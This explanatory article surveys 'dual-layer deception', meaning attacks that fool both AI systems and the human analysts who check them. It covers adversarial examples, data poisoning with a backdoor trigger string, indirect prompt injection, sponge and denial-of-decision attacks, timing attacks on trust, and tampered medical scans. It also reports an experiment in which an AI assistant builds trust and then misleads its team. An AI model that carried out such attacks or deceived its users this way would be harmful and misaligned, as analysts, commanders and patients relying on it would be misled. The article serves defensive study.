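# Dual-layer deception: attacks on both the AI and the analyst in human-machine teams

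## How human-machine teams work and where an adversary can attack them

In a human-machine team, an AI system processes information and a person, the analyst, interprets its output and makes or approves the final judgement. Examples include an intelligence analyst who reads machine-sorted satellite images and a radiologist whose software marks suspicious scans. A main argument for such teams is that each member can catch the other's mistakes. In dual-layer deception, an adversary influences both the AI's output and the analyst's interpretation of it, so that neither member corrects the other.

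Intelligence agencies build human-machine teams because they collect far more than people can read. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Britain's defence science laboratory, Dstl, estimates that going through everything by hand would take millions of analysts. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, uses AI so routinely that it puts a standard notice on machine-made products saying that the product "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The first person with a chance to catch an error in those products may be the commander or official who reads them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday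 "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, drafting reports and testing conclusions.

### From the sensor to the decision

Intelligence services traditionally describe their work as a cycle of planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. For the master's thesis *Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, Lievisse Adriaanse (2024) searched the published research for attacks on each of the three middle stages.

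Given a satellite photograph of an airfield, a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures marks the aircraft and vehicles and gives each detection a confidence score. Software brings the unusual detections to an analyst, who compares them with older images, intercepted messages and other reports, then writes an assessment that a commander acts on. Maven, the NGA's image-recognition programme, works much like this. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as producing large volumes of detections, directing analysts to anything abnormal and feeding its results into multiple other platforms. A single wrong label can therefore appear in several places, and an analyst who sees it twice may count it as two pieces of evidence.

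The adversary can begin by altering the airfield itself. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage to deceive human observers, and physical changes can also deceive a model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Lievisse Adriaanse reviews patches, textures and optical tricks that make the image-recognition systems on drones misclassify objects. If the software reports an aircraft that isn't there, an analyst at least sees the image, but if it misses a real one, the analyst may not, because analysts look at the images the software flags.

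An adversary can also attack the training data through data poisoning, which means planting false or crafted material in it. Developers scrape this data from a vast range of websites, and the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains listed in a published dataset and replace their content. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, a hidden response that activates only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Lievisse Adriaanse gives the example of the string "p0s1t1v3". If an attacker plants it in training texts labelled as positive, the model may learn to rate any text containing it as positive, whatever the text's tone. Ordinary writing almost never contains such a string, so routine testing is unlikely to activate the backdoor.

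Before an analyst reads an intercepted radio message, one model may turn the speech into text, another translate it, a third pick out names and places, and a language model summarise the result. Lievisse Adriaanse cites an experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues, who poisoned a speech recogniser's training data so that it wrote "oh" for the spoken word "four". Their attacks succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues poisoned as little as 0.02% of a translation system's training set and got the system to attach the word "reprobate" to Albert Einstein. These are laboratory results on systems older than today's language models. Lievisse Adriaanse extends the idea to intelligence work in a thought experiment, in which "four" becomes "no" in an intercepted count of missile launchers heading for a border. An analyst working from the transcript would have no reason to check the recording,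 where the word is still "four".

An adversary can attack an assistant after training through the documents it retrieves. Many assistants built on language models search a database or the web before answering and add the results to the model's input. In indirect prompt injection, an adversary hides instructions in a document, email or web page, and the assistant follows them when it reads the text for a user. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST reports that researchers have used it to produce wrong summaries, insert answers the attacker chose and suppress particular sources. The instructions can be in a part of the page that a human reader does not see. An adversary can also plant documents that contain false information but no instructions. This is also a form of data poisoning, though NIST lists it under indirect prompt injection.

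These routes require very different kinds of access. NIST distinguishes between control over training data, over the documents a model reads and over the model's parameters. Anyone can publish a web page, but few outsiders could alter a model inside an intelligence agency.

The analyst usually sees an answer with some sign of how confident the system is, and often a reason. An adversary can change the confidence without changing the answer. An image classifier gives its confidence as a number, but a language model often expresses it through wording. Lievisse Adriaanse imagines a system that should rate it 85% likely that Russia is developing nuclear weapons in space, but an attack has lowered its estimate to 51%. The summary would show neither figure. It would describe the evidence as divided instead of reporting a high likelihood, so the analyst would have no number to question. An adversary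 can also target the explanation, since a plausible reason can lead even a careful reader to accept a wrong answer.

The last points of attack are the analyst's attention and expectations. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, conclude from a review of earlier research that people tend to follow an AI under tight deadlines, and that they check it less carefully once it has been right a few times. An adversary can wait for a busy night, or let the system build up a good record before corrupting it. An adversary can also shape the analyst's expectations without access to the software. For example, a rumour that arrives through one channel can prepare the analyst to believe a doctored image that arrives through another.

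How much a person can correct at the end of this chain depends on the question. If the AI misreads a number plate, anyone can check it against the photograph and correct it. Lievisse Adriaanse argues that most intelligence questions allow no such comparison, and that people who do not know what the right result would look like cannot verify the AI's. According to Dstl, analysts often compare the system's answer with answers from other sources, which is a safeguard as long as the adversary has not compromised those sources too.

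### Automation bias, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's incorrect direction. An attacker can encourage the first kind of error by hiding an aircraft from the detector, or the second by planting a false one.

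Kahn and colleagues' main military example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. According to Kahn and colleagues, operators readily agreed with the system because of rote training, official guidance that made automatic engagement the default, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

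People also ignore machines that are working correctly. In 1988 the Aegis combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation, in a navy that trained its crews to put human judgement first. Their account fits a misreading under extreme stress at least as well, since the crew seem not to have taken in what the system displayed. No adversary tampered with Patriot or Aegis, but trained crews still made both kinds of error, and an attacker may only need to encourage whichever one is useful.

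Trust and reliance are different, and measuring one often reveals little about the other. Trust is what a person believes or reports about how dependable the AI is. Reliance is what the person does, which researchers measure by how often the final decision follows the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A person may also trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them. A questionnaire about trust can therefore miss an attack that has changed decisions.

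A measure of reliance also has to account for which advice was right, not just how often people agree with the machine, because over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose an AI is correct in 95 cases out of 100 and the analyst accepts every answer. The team scores 95%, but an adversary who can choose which cases the AI gets wrong meets no resistance from the analyst. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. They found 22 studies that measured it with objective metrics, but 20 of those tested novices, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to professional analysts.

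### Five forms of attack

Attacks on a human-machine team take five forms, according to what happens to the machine and what happens to the person.

A single input can fool both the model and the analyst. For example, a classifier might label a shed in a doctored photograph as a missile launcher, and the analyst might see a launcher too. Researchers have made images that deceive both models and people who see them only briefly. Fan and colleagues object that such tests mostly show the image to the person and the model separately, whereas an analyst at work sees it with the model's label already attached.

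Alternatively, the adversary corrupts only the machine's output and counts on the person to accept it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an experiment with teams of people, an AI assistant made no attacks for ten rounds and then tried to mislead the team. The attack came only through the assistant's advice, which had given participants no cause for suspicion until then.

An attacker can also pair a wrong output with an adversarial explanation, a rationale written to make the output convincing. This targets the analyst's ability to check the output, because the reasons the analyst would examine are part of the deception.

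An attacker can disrupt the team without causing the machine to make errors. Lowering the machine's confidence makes it hand case after case to a human, whose attention eventually runs out. Tag and colleagues proposed this attack in *DDoD* (2022) and called it "dual denial of decision".

In the remaining form, the adversary damages trust so that people ignore true outputs. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023) deals with attacks that aim to reduce human trust and reliance. The damage could outlast the attack. Dstl remarks that untrusted systems worth millions of pounds sit covered in dust in cupboards around the world. This aim conflicts with getting people to accept false outputs. Fan and colleagues observe that people stop following the system after a few conspicuous errors, and its false outputs then no longer influence their decisions. An adversary who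 wants the analyst to believe a lie therefore has to limit the errors, but can make them obvious if the aim is to have the analyst disregard a true warning.

### What the term covers

"Dual-layer deception" is a descriptive label with no agreed definition. Lievisse Adriaanse uses it in the thesis's discussion chapter for attacks on both the AI's output and the analysts who interpret it, and applies it to dual denial of decision. That attack lowers the AI's confidence without changing its classification, so the term as used there does not require the AI to give a false answer.

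In dual-layer deception, an outside adversary does the deceiving, and the AI is a target or a tool. The term excludes AI systems that deceive users for their own aims and unintentional machine errors such as Patriot's. An attack differs from an error because someone intended it, but the analyst cannot see that intent on a screen, since a poisoned model and a badly trained one may give exactly the same wrong label.

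Researchers mostly use other names for dual-layer deception. *DASH* (2025) simulates a surveillance mission with ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. It treats all three as possible targets and refers to insider attacks on the "human-machine trust boundary". Fan and colleagues write about human factors in adversarial analysis, and tried to count the papers on the subject. They took a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, filtered it by keyword and by how similar the abstracts were to set topics, and checked the remaining papers by hand. They found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. The automatic filters may have dropped relevant papers, but even ten times as many would be less than 1% of the list. The list does not cover psychology or military research.

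## Theory: why two checks can fail together

### Hiding the real and showing the false

Military writers developed a theory of deceiving people decades before analysts worked with AI, and most of it applies to human-machine teams. The American deception scholar Barton Whaley held that every deception either hides something real or shows something false. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, uses Whaley's 1982 list of six methods. Adversaries can hide something real by masking it (making it invisible), repackaging it (disguising it as something else) or dazzling the observer (adding so much confusion that it no longer stands out). They can show something false by mimicking a real thing, inventing a new one or decoying (drawing attention elsewhere).

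The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone?* (1989) describes how a planner combines these methods by first deciding what the enemy should believe, then what to hide and what to display in its place. The false story has to be simple, consistent and credible, and the enemy must be able to verify it from other sources. In a human-machine team, the AI's output can look like one of those sources. In that case, an adversary who fools the AI also supplies the confirmation the analyst was going to look for.

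*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) uses experimental psychology to explain why targets of deception believe false stories. Its main conclusion is that reinforcing what people already believe is far easier than changing their minds. People fit new information into their existing picture, so even leaks and contradictory reports seldom ruin a deception that agrees with it. During the Second World War, for example, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, to make its other double agents look more credible. The Germans went on believing the agent was loyal, however blatantly he behaved.

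"Perception", a chapter in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly flashed playing cards on a screen, including some trick cards with red spades or black hearts. Participants identified the normal cards faster and more accurately than the trick ones. Learning that some cards were deceptive helped them identify the trick cards, but still nowhere near as well as the normal ones, even though the pictures were simple and there were only two possible colours.

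Historical evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker than it looks. Heuer cites Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Every case also included some warning. Failed deceptions probably left fewer traces for historians to find, so the true success rate may be well below 91%. The 79% figure does not show that exploiting preconceptions works better, because there is no accompanying success rate for deceptions that contradicted them.

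Making analysts more suspicious is not an easy remedy. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fake and dismissed four of the five that were genuine leaks. Ten cases are very few, but Heuer offers a plausible explanation. Analysts who distrust all their evidence have little to go on except their preconceptions, so they tend to throw out reports that don't fit them. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's genuine offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack.

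An AI system may not correct an analyst's preconceptions, because both may have learned from the same past. Imagine that a neighbouring army has held an exercise at the same base every spring for ten years. The analyst remembers ten harmless exercises, and developers trained the classifier on images of them labelled "exercise". If the army's preparations for an invasion look like an eleventh exercise, the classifier will label them "exercise" and the analyst will accept the label, both for the same reason.

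Heuer also found that people handle partly reliable evidence badly. They tend to either accept or reject a source, then treat whatever they accepted as certain. If an assessment depends on three independent machine labels, each 80% reliable, the chance that all three are right is about 51%, but an analyst who has accepted each label may feel no doubt. Most of Heuer's evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and some comes from informal classroom demonstrations with intelligence analysts. Heuer acknowledges that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a historical mistake.

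The analyst also has beliefs about the AI itself, and an adversary can target them directly. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, sorts the reasons people trust an AI system into rational, affective (emotional) and normative (social) ones. Only the rational reasons depend on how trustworthy the system is. Thompson argues that an adversary can therefore produce unjustified trust in a compromised system, or unjustified mistrust of a sound one, without touching the software.

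### Mimicry, obfuscation and overcommitment

*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) applies similar ideas to teams that include language models. Its main security example is attribution, or working out who is behind a cyberattack. A language model proposes several explanations for the observed activity, software scores how well each one fits, and human experts judge how the explanations conflict and how much certainty the decision requires. The attackers know that someone will analyse their behaviour, so they can plan it with that in mind.

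Pareschi describes three deception patterns. In mimicry, the attackers imitate another group's known habits so that the defenders prepare for the wrong opponent. In obfuscation, they leave evidence that fits no explanation well enough to act on, so the defenders keep investigating. In misdirection by overcommitment, they strengthen the evidence for a wrong explanation that the defenders are already inclined to accept, until the defenders act on it with confidence. Pareschi considers this last pattern the most consequential, and it is the closest of the three to Heuer's advice to reinforce existing beliefs.

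A team is vulnerable to overcommitment because its members can persuade each other. For example, a language model fluently names a culprit, a specialised classifier returns a high score, and the analyst considers the matter settled because two systems agree. Pareschi calls this premature convergence. The agreement is weak evidence if both systems responded to the same planted clue.

Pareschi's remedy is to delay the decision until one explanation scores above a threshold and leads every incompatible explanation by a set margin. In a worked example, intruders enter through a software supplier, lie dormant for about 90 days, collect credentials and hide their theft of data among routine backups. Sophisticated criminals, as an explanation, score 0.832, a patient state intelligence service 0.812, and a state posing as criminals 0.799. All three exceed the threshold of 0.75, but the first leads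 the second by only 0.020, and the rule requires 0.10. The system therefore gives no verdict and lists the evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, such as whether the intruders ever try to make money from their access.

In this example the rule stops the team from treating a tiny lead as an identification. It would not stop a successful overcommitment attack, in which the planted evidence creates a large lead, and Pareschi accepts that no method can fully neutralise an adversary who models the method itself. Attackers who use obfuscation benefit from the rule, because they want the defenders to wait. The scores also partly measure how closely written descriptions of the evidence resemble those of known tactics, and a mimic tries to increase that resemblance. The software can score only the explanations on its list, so it will miss the right one if neither the language model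 nor the analyst thinks of it.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Two checks are much safer than one if their misses are independent, because their miss rates then multiply. As an invented example, suppose the machine misses 10% of deceptive items, the analyst independently misses 20%, and the team catches an item if either member does. The team then misses 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of deceptive items.

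Independence means that the analyst is no more likely to miss an item because the machine missed it. There are two ordinary reasons to doubt this. Some items, such as very good forgeries, are hard for software and people alike. Automation bias can also make the analyst look less carefully at an item already marked as safe. Suppose the analyst misses 60% of the items that the machine has wrongly cleared. The team now misses 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, three times as many.

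Testing the two members separately would not reveal the difference. The table follows 1,000 deceptive items through both cases.

| | Analyst misses among the 100 the machine missed | Analyst misses among the 900 the machine caught | Analyst's total misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 20 | 180 | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Dependent misses | 60 | 140 | 200 (20%) | 60 (6%) |

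The machine scores 90% and the analyst 80% in both rows. Anyone who multiplies their published miss rates will expect 20 joint failures and get 60. A correlation of about 0.33 between their misses is enough to triple the joint failures. To detect this, a tester has to give both the same items and count how often they fail together, preferably with the analyst seeing the machine's output as usual.

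The order of work can matter even more. If the analyst sees only what the machine flags, the team misses the 10% that the machine lets through and another 18% when the analyst wrongly dismisses a fifth of the flagged items, for a total of 28%. This is worse than either member working alone. People are also poor at noticing omissions. Heuer cites an experiment in which Fischhoff and colleagues gave participants an incomplete diagram of the ways a system could fail, and even experts did not notice that obvious branches were missing.

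These rates describe deceptive items in general, but an adversary can choose which items to send. Suppose the adversary tests drafts against a similar model, studies how analysts work, and selects an item that passes the machine 80% of the time and, once the machine has cleared it, passes the analyst 70% of the time. The item has a 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%, chance of passing both checks. The team's test results have not changed, and it would still catch 98% of ordinary deceptive items if its misses on those were independent. If the adversary makes two separate attempts at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%, although a failed first attempt might make the team more alert.

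An adversary may find these odds hard to achieve because it is difficult to test a forgery on the analyst beforehand. Anyone can run a forged image through a public classifier repeatedly, but few outsiders can watch an intelligence analyst react to it. Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, warns that deceivers may engage in wishful thinking about how their campaign will work. They also have to understand how the target sees the world, coordinate several government departments, and keep accurate information from reaching the target while the false story spreads. A single genuine report from an unexpected source could expose a forgery that passed both checks. The 56% therefore illustrates what happens if an adversary succeeds in preparing for both members, but it doesn't indicate how often that happens.

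### Rare deceptions and missing feedback

Most of what an analyst reads is genuine, so even a good detector is hard to use. In another invented example, 1 item in 1,000 is deceptive, and the detector catches 90% of the deceptive items but raises a false alarm on 5% of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 items, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Under 2% of the 5,085 alerts are correct.

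The analyst must check about 55 false alerts for every real one. To make half the alerts real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%. Improving detection hardly helps, because even if the system caught all 100 deceptive items, about 98% of the alerts would still be false.

An independent second check would help a lot. If an analyst recognises 80% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, 72 real alerts and about 250 false ones remain, which raises the share of real alerts to roughly 22%. But an analyst who has just dismissed 55 alerts in a row may examine the next one less carefully. An analyst who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 98% of the time but would miss every real one.

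An adversary can make this worse by setting off alarms on purpose. Heuer describes how this could work against military watch offices, whose staff are hard to lull because they spend their time looking for signs of an attack. The deceiver can instead provoke several alerts when no attack is coming, so that the staff become more sceptical of later warnings. The same method would work on a detector's alert queue. The adversary wouldn't need to understand the model deeply, and would only need harmless items that reliably trigger it.

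Experience would normally correct an analyst who trusts a system too much or too little, but a successful deception provides no correction. The team's records list a missed forgery as a genuine item, correctly accepted. If the adversary in the earlier example, whose items get through 56% of the time, sends 100 items, the team catches 44. Its records then show 44 catches and no misses, an apparent catch rate of 100%.

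False alarms, in contrast, produce feedback, because someone investigates them and finds nothing. The analyst therefore regularly sees evidence that the detector is too sensitive, but almost none that it is too lenient. An analyst who learns sensibly from this record will gradually become less suspicious. If developers retrain the model on the analyst's decisions, it could learn the same error, because missed forgeries would be labelled "genuine" in the training data.

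According to Heuer, experiments generally found that giving analysts more information raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, because they interpreted the new material through the same assumptions. Analysts who follow a subject day by day are particularly prone to this. An American review after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's without looking at the reports as a whole, and no single item was enough to change their minds.

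People may keep a false impression even after they learn that the evidence for it was false. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and the experimenters gave them success or failure scores that had nothing to do with their answers. After the experimenters explained this, participants still tended to judge their ability by the scores. Heuer applies the finding to double agents, whose reports may continue to influence an intelligence service after it learns that the enemy controlled the agents. Similarly, an analyst may keep the impression of a country or person that a poisoned AI model gave them, even after engineers remove the model.

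There are ways to supply the missing feedback. In *DDoD*, Tag and colleagues suggest borrowing "golden questions" from online piecework, where employers check workers by mixing tasks with known answers into the normal flow. These tasks reveal misses that would otherwise go unnoticed, provided the tasks resemble what the adversary would send. Heuer recommends testing each piece of evidence against several rival explanations, an idea behind what are now called structured analytic techniques.

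### Denial of decision

An adversary can also defeat two checks without getting a false item past either. A classifier is least confident about inputs near the boundary between classes. An ordinary adversarial example crosses that boundary, so the model confidently gives the wrong class. The dual denial of decision attack in *DDoD* moves the input close to the boundary without crossing it, so the machine refers the case to a human.

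Dual denial of decision extends the sponge attack to people. In a sponge attack, an input makes a model consume as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov and colleagues used one to slow Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds per response. A sponge attack needs no more requests than normal use, so limiting the number of requests does not stop it. An organisation can rent more computers within minutes, but it cannot recruit and train more analysts that quickly.

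Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system processes 10,000 items a day and refers the least certain 2%, or 200 items, to an analyst. At two minutes per review, the analyst can complete 240 in an eight-hour day. An attack then makes a further 5% of the items uncertain, which raises the daily total to 700. To finish them all, the analyst would have to spend about 41 seconds on each. At the usual pace, 460 remain at the end of the first day and 2,300 at the end of the fifth. If the attack stops then, the analyst can review only 40 items from the backlog each day and needs 58 working days to clear it.

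More than 40 extra uncertain items a day, or 0.4% of the traffic, would start a backlog that grows for as long as the attack continues, so the attacker doesn't need all 500. If the attacker wants to hide one item among the 700 and the analyst picks 240 at random, that item has about a one-in-three chance of being reviewed that day. The managers could let the machine decide more of the uncertain cases by itself, but then the attacker would have removed the human check on those cases.

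Tag and colleagues expect the damage to go beyond delay. They cite research finding that people's performance declines significantly during demanding tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Heavy mental effort and stress also leave less attention for anything unexpected, which makes people more susceptible to other attacks. The machine's low confidence may also lead the analyst to doubt a case that would otherwise have looked clear. A flood of uncertain cases could therefore be both an attack in itself and preparation for a later forgery.

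The scenarios differ widely in how much the attacker has to do. At passport control, cameras that photograph a traveller's face also record the background. An attacker who bought or hijacked an advertising screen behind the queue could show patterns that disrupt face recognition for everyone who passes, which would send them all to human officers. A sticker that makes a licence plate hard to read affects only one car. In an emergency loan programme, applicants could add words associated with risk, so that more applications need a human decision and urgent ones wait. In medicine, an attack might lower the confidence of a diagnosis and highlight the wrong part of a scan, so the doctor would spend time on healthy tissue.

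The proposal is plausible, but Tag and colleagues did not run an experiment. They leave open how vulnerable real teams are and whether an attacker can craft inputs that affect both the machine and the person at once. The queue calculation treats every case as separate and equally difficult. A real team would put urgent cases first, and 500 items with the same strange background would probably attract attention as a group. An overloaded queue, unlike a successful forgery, shows defenders that something is wrong, though they may not know whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a busy day.

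### When to attack

The timing of an attack matters because visible errors reduce the attacker's influence. Fan and colleagues consider an attack that fools the model only halfway successful, since the human also has to accept the wrong answer. In their view, an attacker can strike often in low-risk tasks such as sorting email, because users check so little, but attacks have to be rarer and subtler where mistakes have serious consequences and users have time to check.

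Little earlier research addresses the question. Fan and colleagues counted nine relevant papers: four on trust in AI, two on human perception and three on ethical or social effects. None fell into their categories for effects on decision-making or for people working in the loop with a model.

They therefore built a mathematical model of a person who works through a series of tasks with an AI. The person has a reliance score, R, and follows the AI whenever the score is at or above a threshold. After each task the score changes according to how well the AI seemed to perform:

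new R = α × old R + (1 − α) × latest performance

The weight α determines how much the past counts. When α is high, one bad result does little to reduce a person's reliance on an AI with a good record, but when α is low, a single visible error can end that reliance at once. Other factors, such as self-confidence and time pressure, can also affect the latest score, but Fan and colleagues left them out when they derived the effects of timing.

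The simulation has ten tasks. The AI is right 80% of the time when not under attack, and the human is right 90% of the time when working alone. Putting these rates into Fan and colleagues' formulas gives the expected number of wrong decisions, assuming that every attack succeeds while the person is relying on the AI.

| Attack | Expected wrong decisions in ten tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| First task only | 1.9 |
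| Last task only | 2.8 |
| First two tasks | 1.9 |
| Last two tasks | 2.7 |
| First and last tasks, with reliance returning after three tasks | 3.3 |

An attack on the first task leaves the team slightly better off than no attack. It causes one error, but it also makes the person stop using the AI, and in this model the person is the better judge. An attacker can avoid this by waiting until the end. Attacking at the beginning and the end does the most damage, because the accurate answers in between give the person time to start trusting the AI again.

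The simulation produced a similar pattern. Fan and colleagues tried every number of attacks from zero to ten, and two did the most harm. Adding more either made no difference or reduced the harm. A pair of attacks was least effective when they were consecutive and most effective when they were widely separated. The team was more vulnerable when the human was less accurate or had a lower threshold for relying on the AI.

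The study had no human participants, so these results follow from its assumptions, although other researchers have tested attack timing on people. Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including how the person's reliance changes, and that the person makes no independent judgement while relying on the AI. They use a low value of α in the derivation because they consider it more realistic, but use 0.8 in the simulation. In one run, they score the AI's performance at 0.3 after an attack. Counting only performance, one attack then lowers reliance from 0.8 to 0.70, which is exactly the threshold. With an α of 0.2, reliance would fall to 0.40. Whether the simulated person abandons the AI after one error can therefore depend on a small change in a number that nobody has measured in analysts.

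Fan and colleagues describe the behavioural rules as simplified and note that the model covers only one person. In a group, people might talk each other out of a false belief or spread it through the systems they share.

One of the two assumptions that matter most for dual-layer deception is that the person can judge the AI's performance after every task. That is reasonable for a driver, who feels the car accelerate towards a stop sign even without having noticed the sign. An intelligence analyst may get no such signal for months, or ever. If nobody notices the errors, the AI still appears to perform well and the analyst keeps relying on it. The attacker then has no reason to hold back and could corrupt all ten decisions.

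The other assumption is that an attack cannot fool the person's own judgement. Suppose the attacker targets all ten tasks, and the person notices the first error and refuses to rely on the AI again. If the assumption holds, the person decides the remaining nine tasks with the usual 10% error rate, for an expected total of 1.9 wrong decisions. But if the doctored items also fool the person 70% of the time, the total rises to 7.3. More attacks then do more damage, even though the person has stopped relying on the AI.

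## Image studies that test machines and experts on the same fakes

Medical imaging gives the clearest measurements of how well people and machines cope with the same forgery. Researchers can give the same file to a practising radiologist and a diagnostic model, then mark both answers. They know the right answer because they made the fake themselves and often have a biopsy or an expert reading of the original, whereas an intelligence agency may never learn whether a photographed missile launcher was real. The main difference from intelligence work is that radiologists seldom have a reason to suspect forgery.

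### Synthetic X-rays

Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries on two sets of X-rays, 264 in total, half real and half AI-generated. The first set contained 154 images of various parts of the body, with fakes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT. The second contained 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers built to generate chest X-rays.

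At first the radiologists did not know the study's purpose. They rated the technical quality of the first set and gave a diagnosis for each image. When the experimenters then asked whether anything seemed unusual, seven of the 17, or 41%, volunteered that some images were AI-generated.

News reports often misstate this figure. AI or Not, a company that promotes its own detector, wrote in a press release that radiologists had identified only 41% of the fakes. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* describes it as the share of radiologists who recognised the images as technically poor. According to the abstract, 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed AI-generated images. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 65%. The figure may also be too high for a hospital, since each radiologist in the study saw 77 fakes and was then asked a question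 that invited them to mention noticing any.

The experimenters next told the radiologists about the fakes and asked them to classify each image as real or synthetic. The radiologists were right 75% of the time on the first set and 70% on the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores on the first set ranged from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. The release also gives a range of 62% to 78% for the second set, but the abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval for the average, so the release may have the wrong label on them.

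Tordjman told RSNA that medical deepfakes "often look too perfect". The clue that radiologists mentioned most often was overly smooth bone, in 47% of cases, followed by uniform grain in 35%, as Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*

Four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, classified the same X-rays. On the first set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had produced the fakes, and its accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images. The four models' scores on that second set ranged from 52% to 89%. A hospital would not know which generator a forger had used, so a model's score on its own images is a poor guide to how well it would detect forgeries there. The tests, which took place between April and August 2025, measured only whether the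 models could tell real images from fake ones, not how often the same fakes would mislead diagnostic software.

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The researchers made 1,280 fake chest X-rays, each showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and mixed them with 320 real ones. Half of the fakes came from a written description alone. For the other half, the generator also received a healthy person's X-ray and added the condition to it.

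Four radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text and 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray. Starting from a real image preserves the patient's anatomy and the image's texture, so the generator has less to produce from scratch. The radiologists caught 45.0% of all the fakes, but this figure isn't comparable with the 75% in the earlier study, which also counts real images that readers correctly accepted. When fake and real images carry equal weight, the radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study scored 68.7%, only slightly below the earlier result. The two studies also used different readers and images, so the newer generators may not explain the gap.

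### Tampered CT scans and mammograms

Someone with access to a hospital's network could alter a real patient's scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. The software cuts out a small cube of the three-dimensional scan, blanks the centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. The researchers trained one network on large nodules to add cancer and another on tiny benign ones to remove it. The software then adds noise like that in the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. The whole process is automatic, so malware could alter the scan before anyone opens it.

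With one hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could reach the scans. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then hid a palm-sized computer between the CT scanner and the network that stores its images. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. A test scan of a medical dummy crossed the network unencrypted. An alteration made at this point would reach both the radiologist and any diagnostic software, so an attacker could deceive both with one intrusion.

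Mirsky and colleagues added cancer to 30 lung scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 alone. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read all 80 without knowing that some were fake, spending about ten minutes on each. The researchers also ran the scans through an AI model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer diagnosis competition in 2017.

| Reader | Found cancer in the 30 scans where it was fake | Found no cancer in the 30 scans where it had been real |
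|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist 3 | 30 | 26 |
| AI model | 30 | 26 |

On the 20 untouched scans, the radiologists and the AI made a single error between them, so incompetence does not explain these results. Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled the AI completely, but their figures show the AI still found cancer in four of the scans from which they had tried to remove it. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, and that was noise in a single scan.

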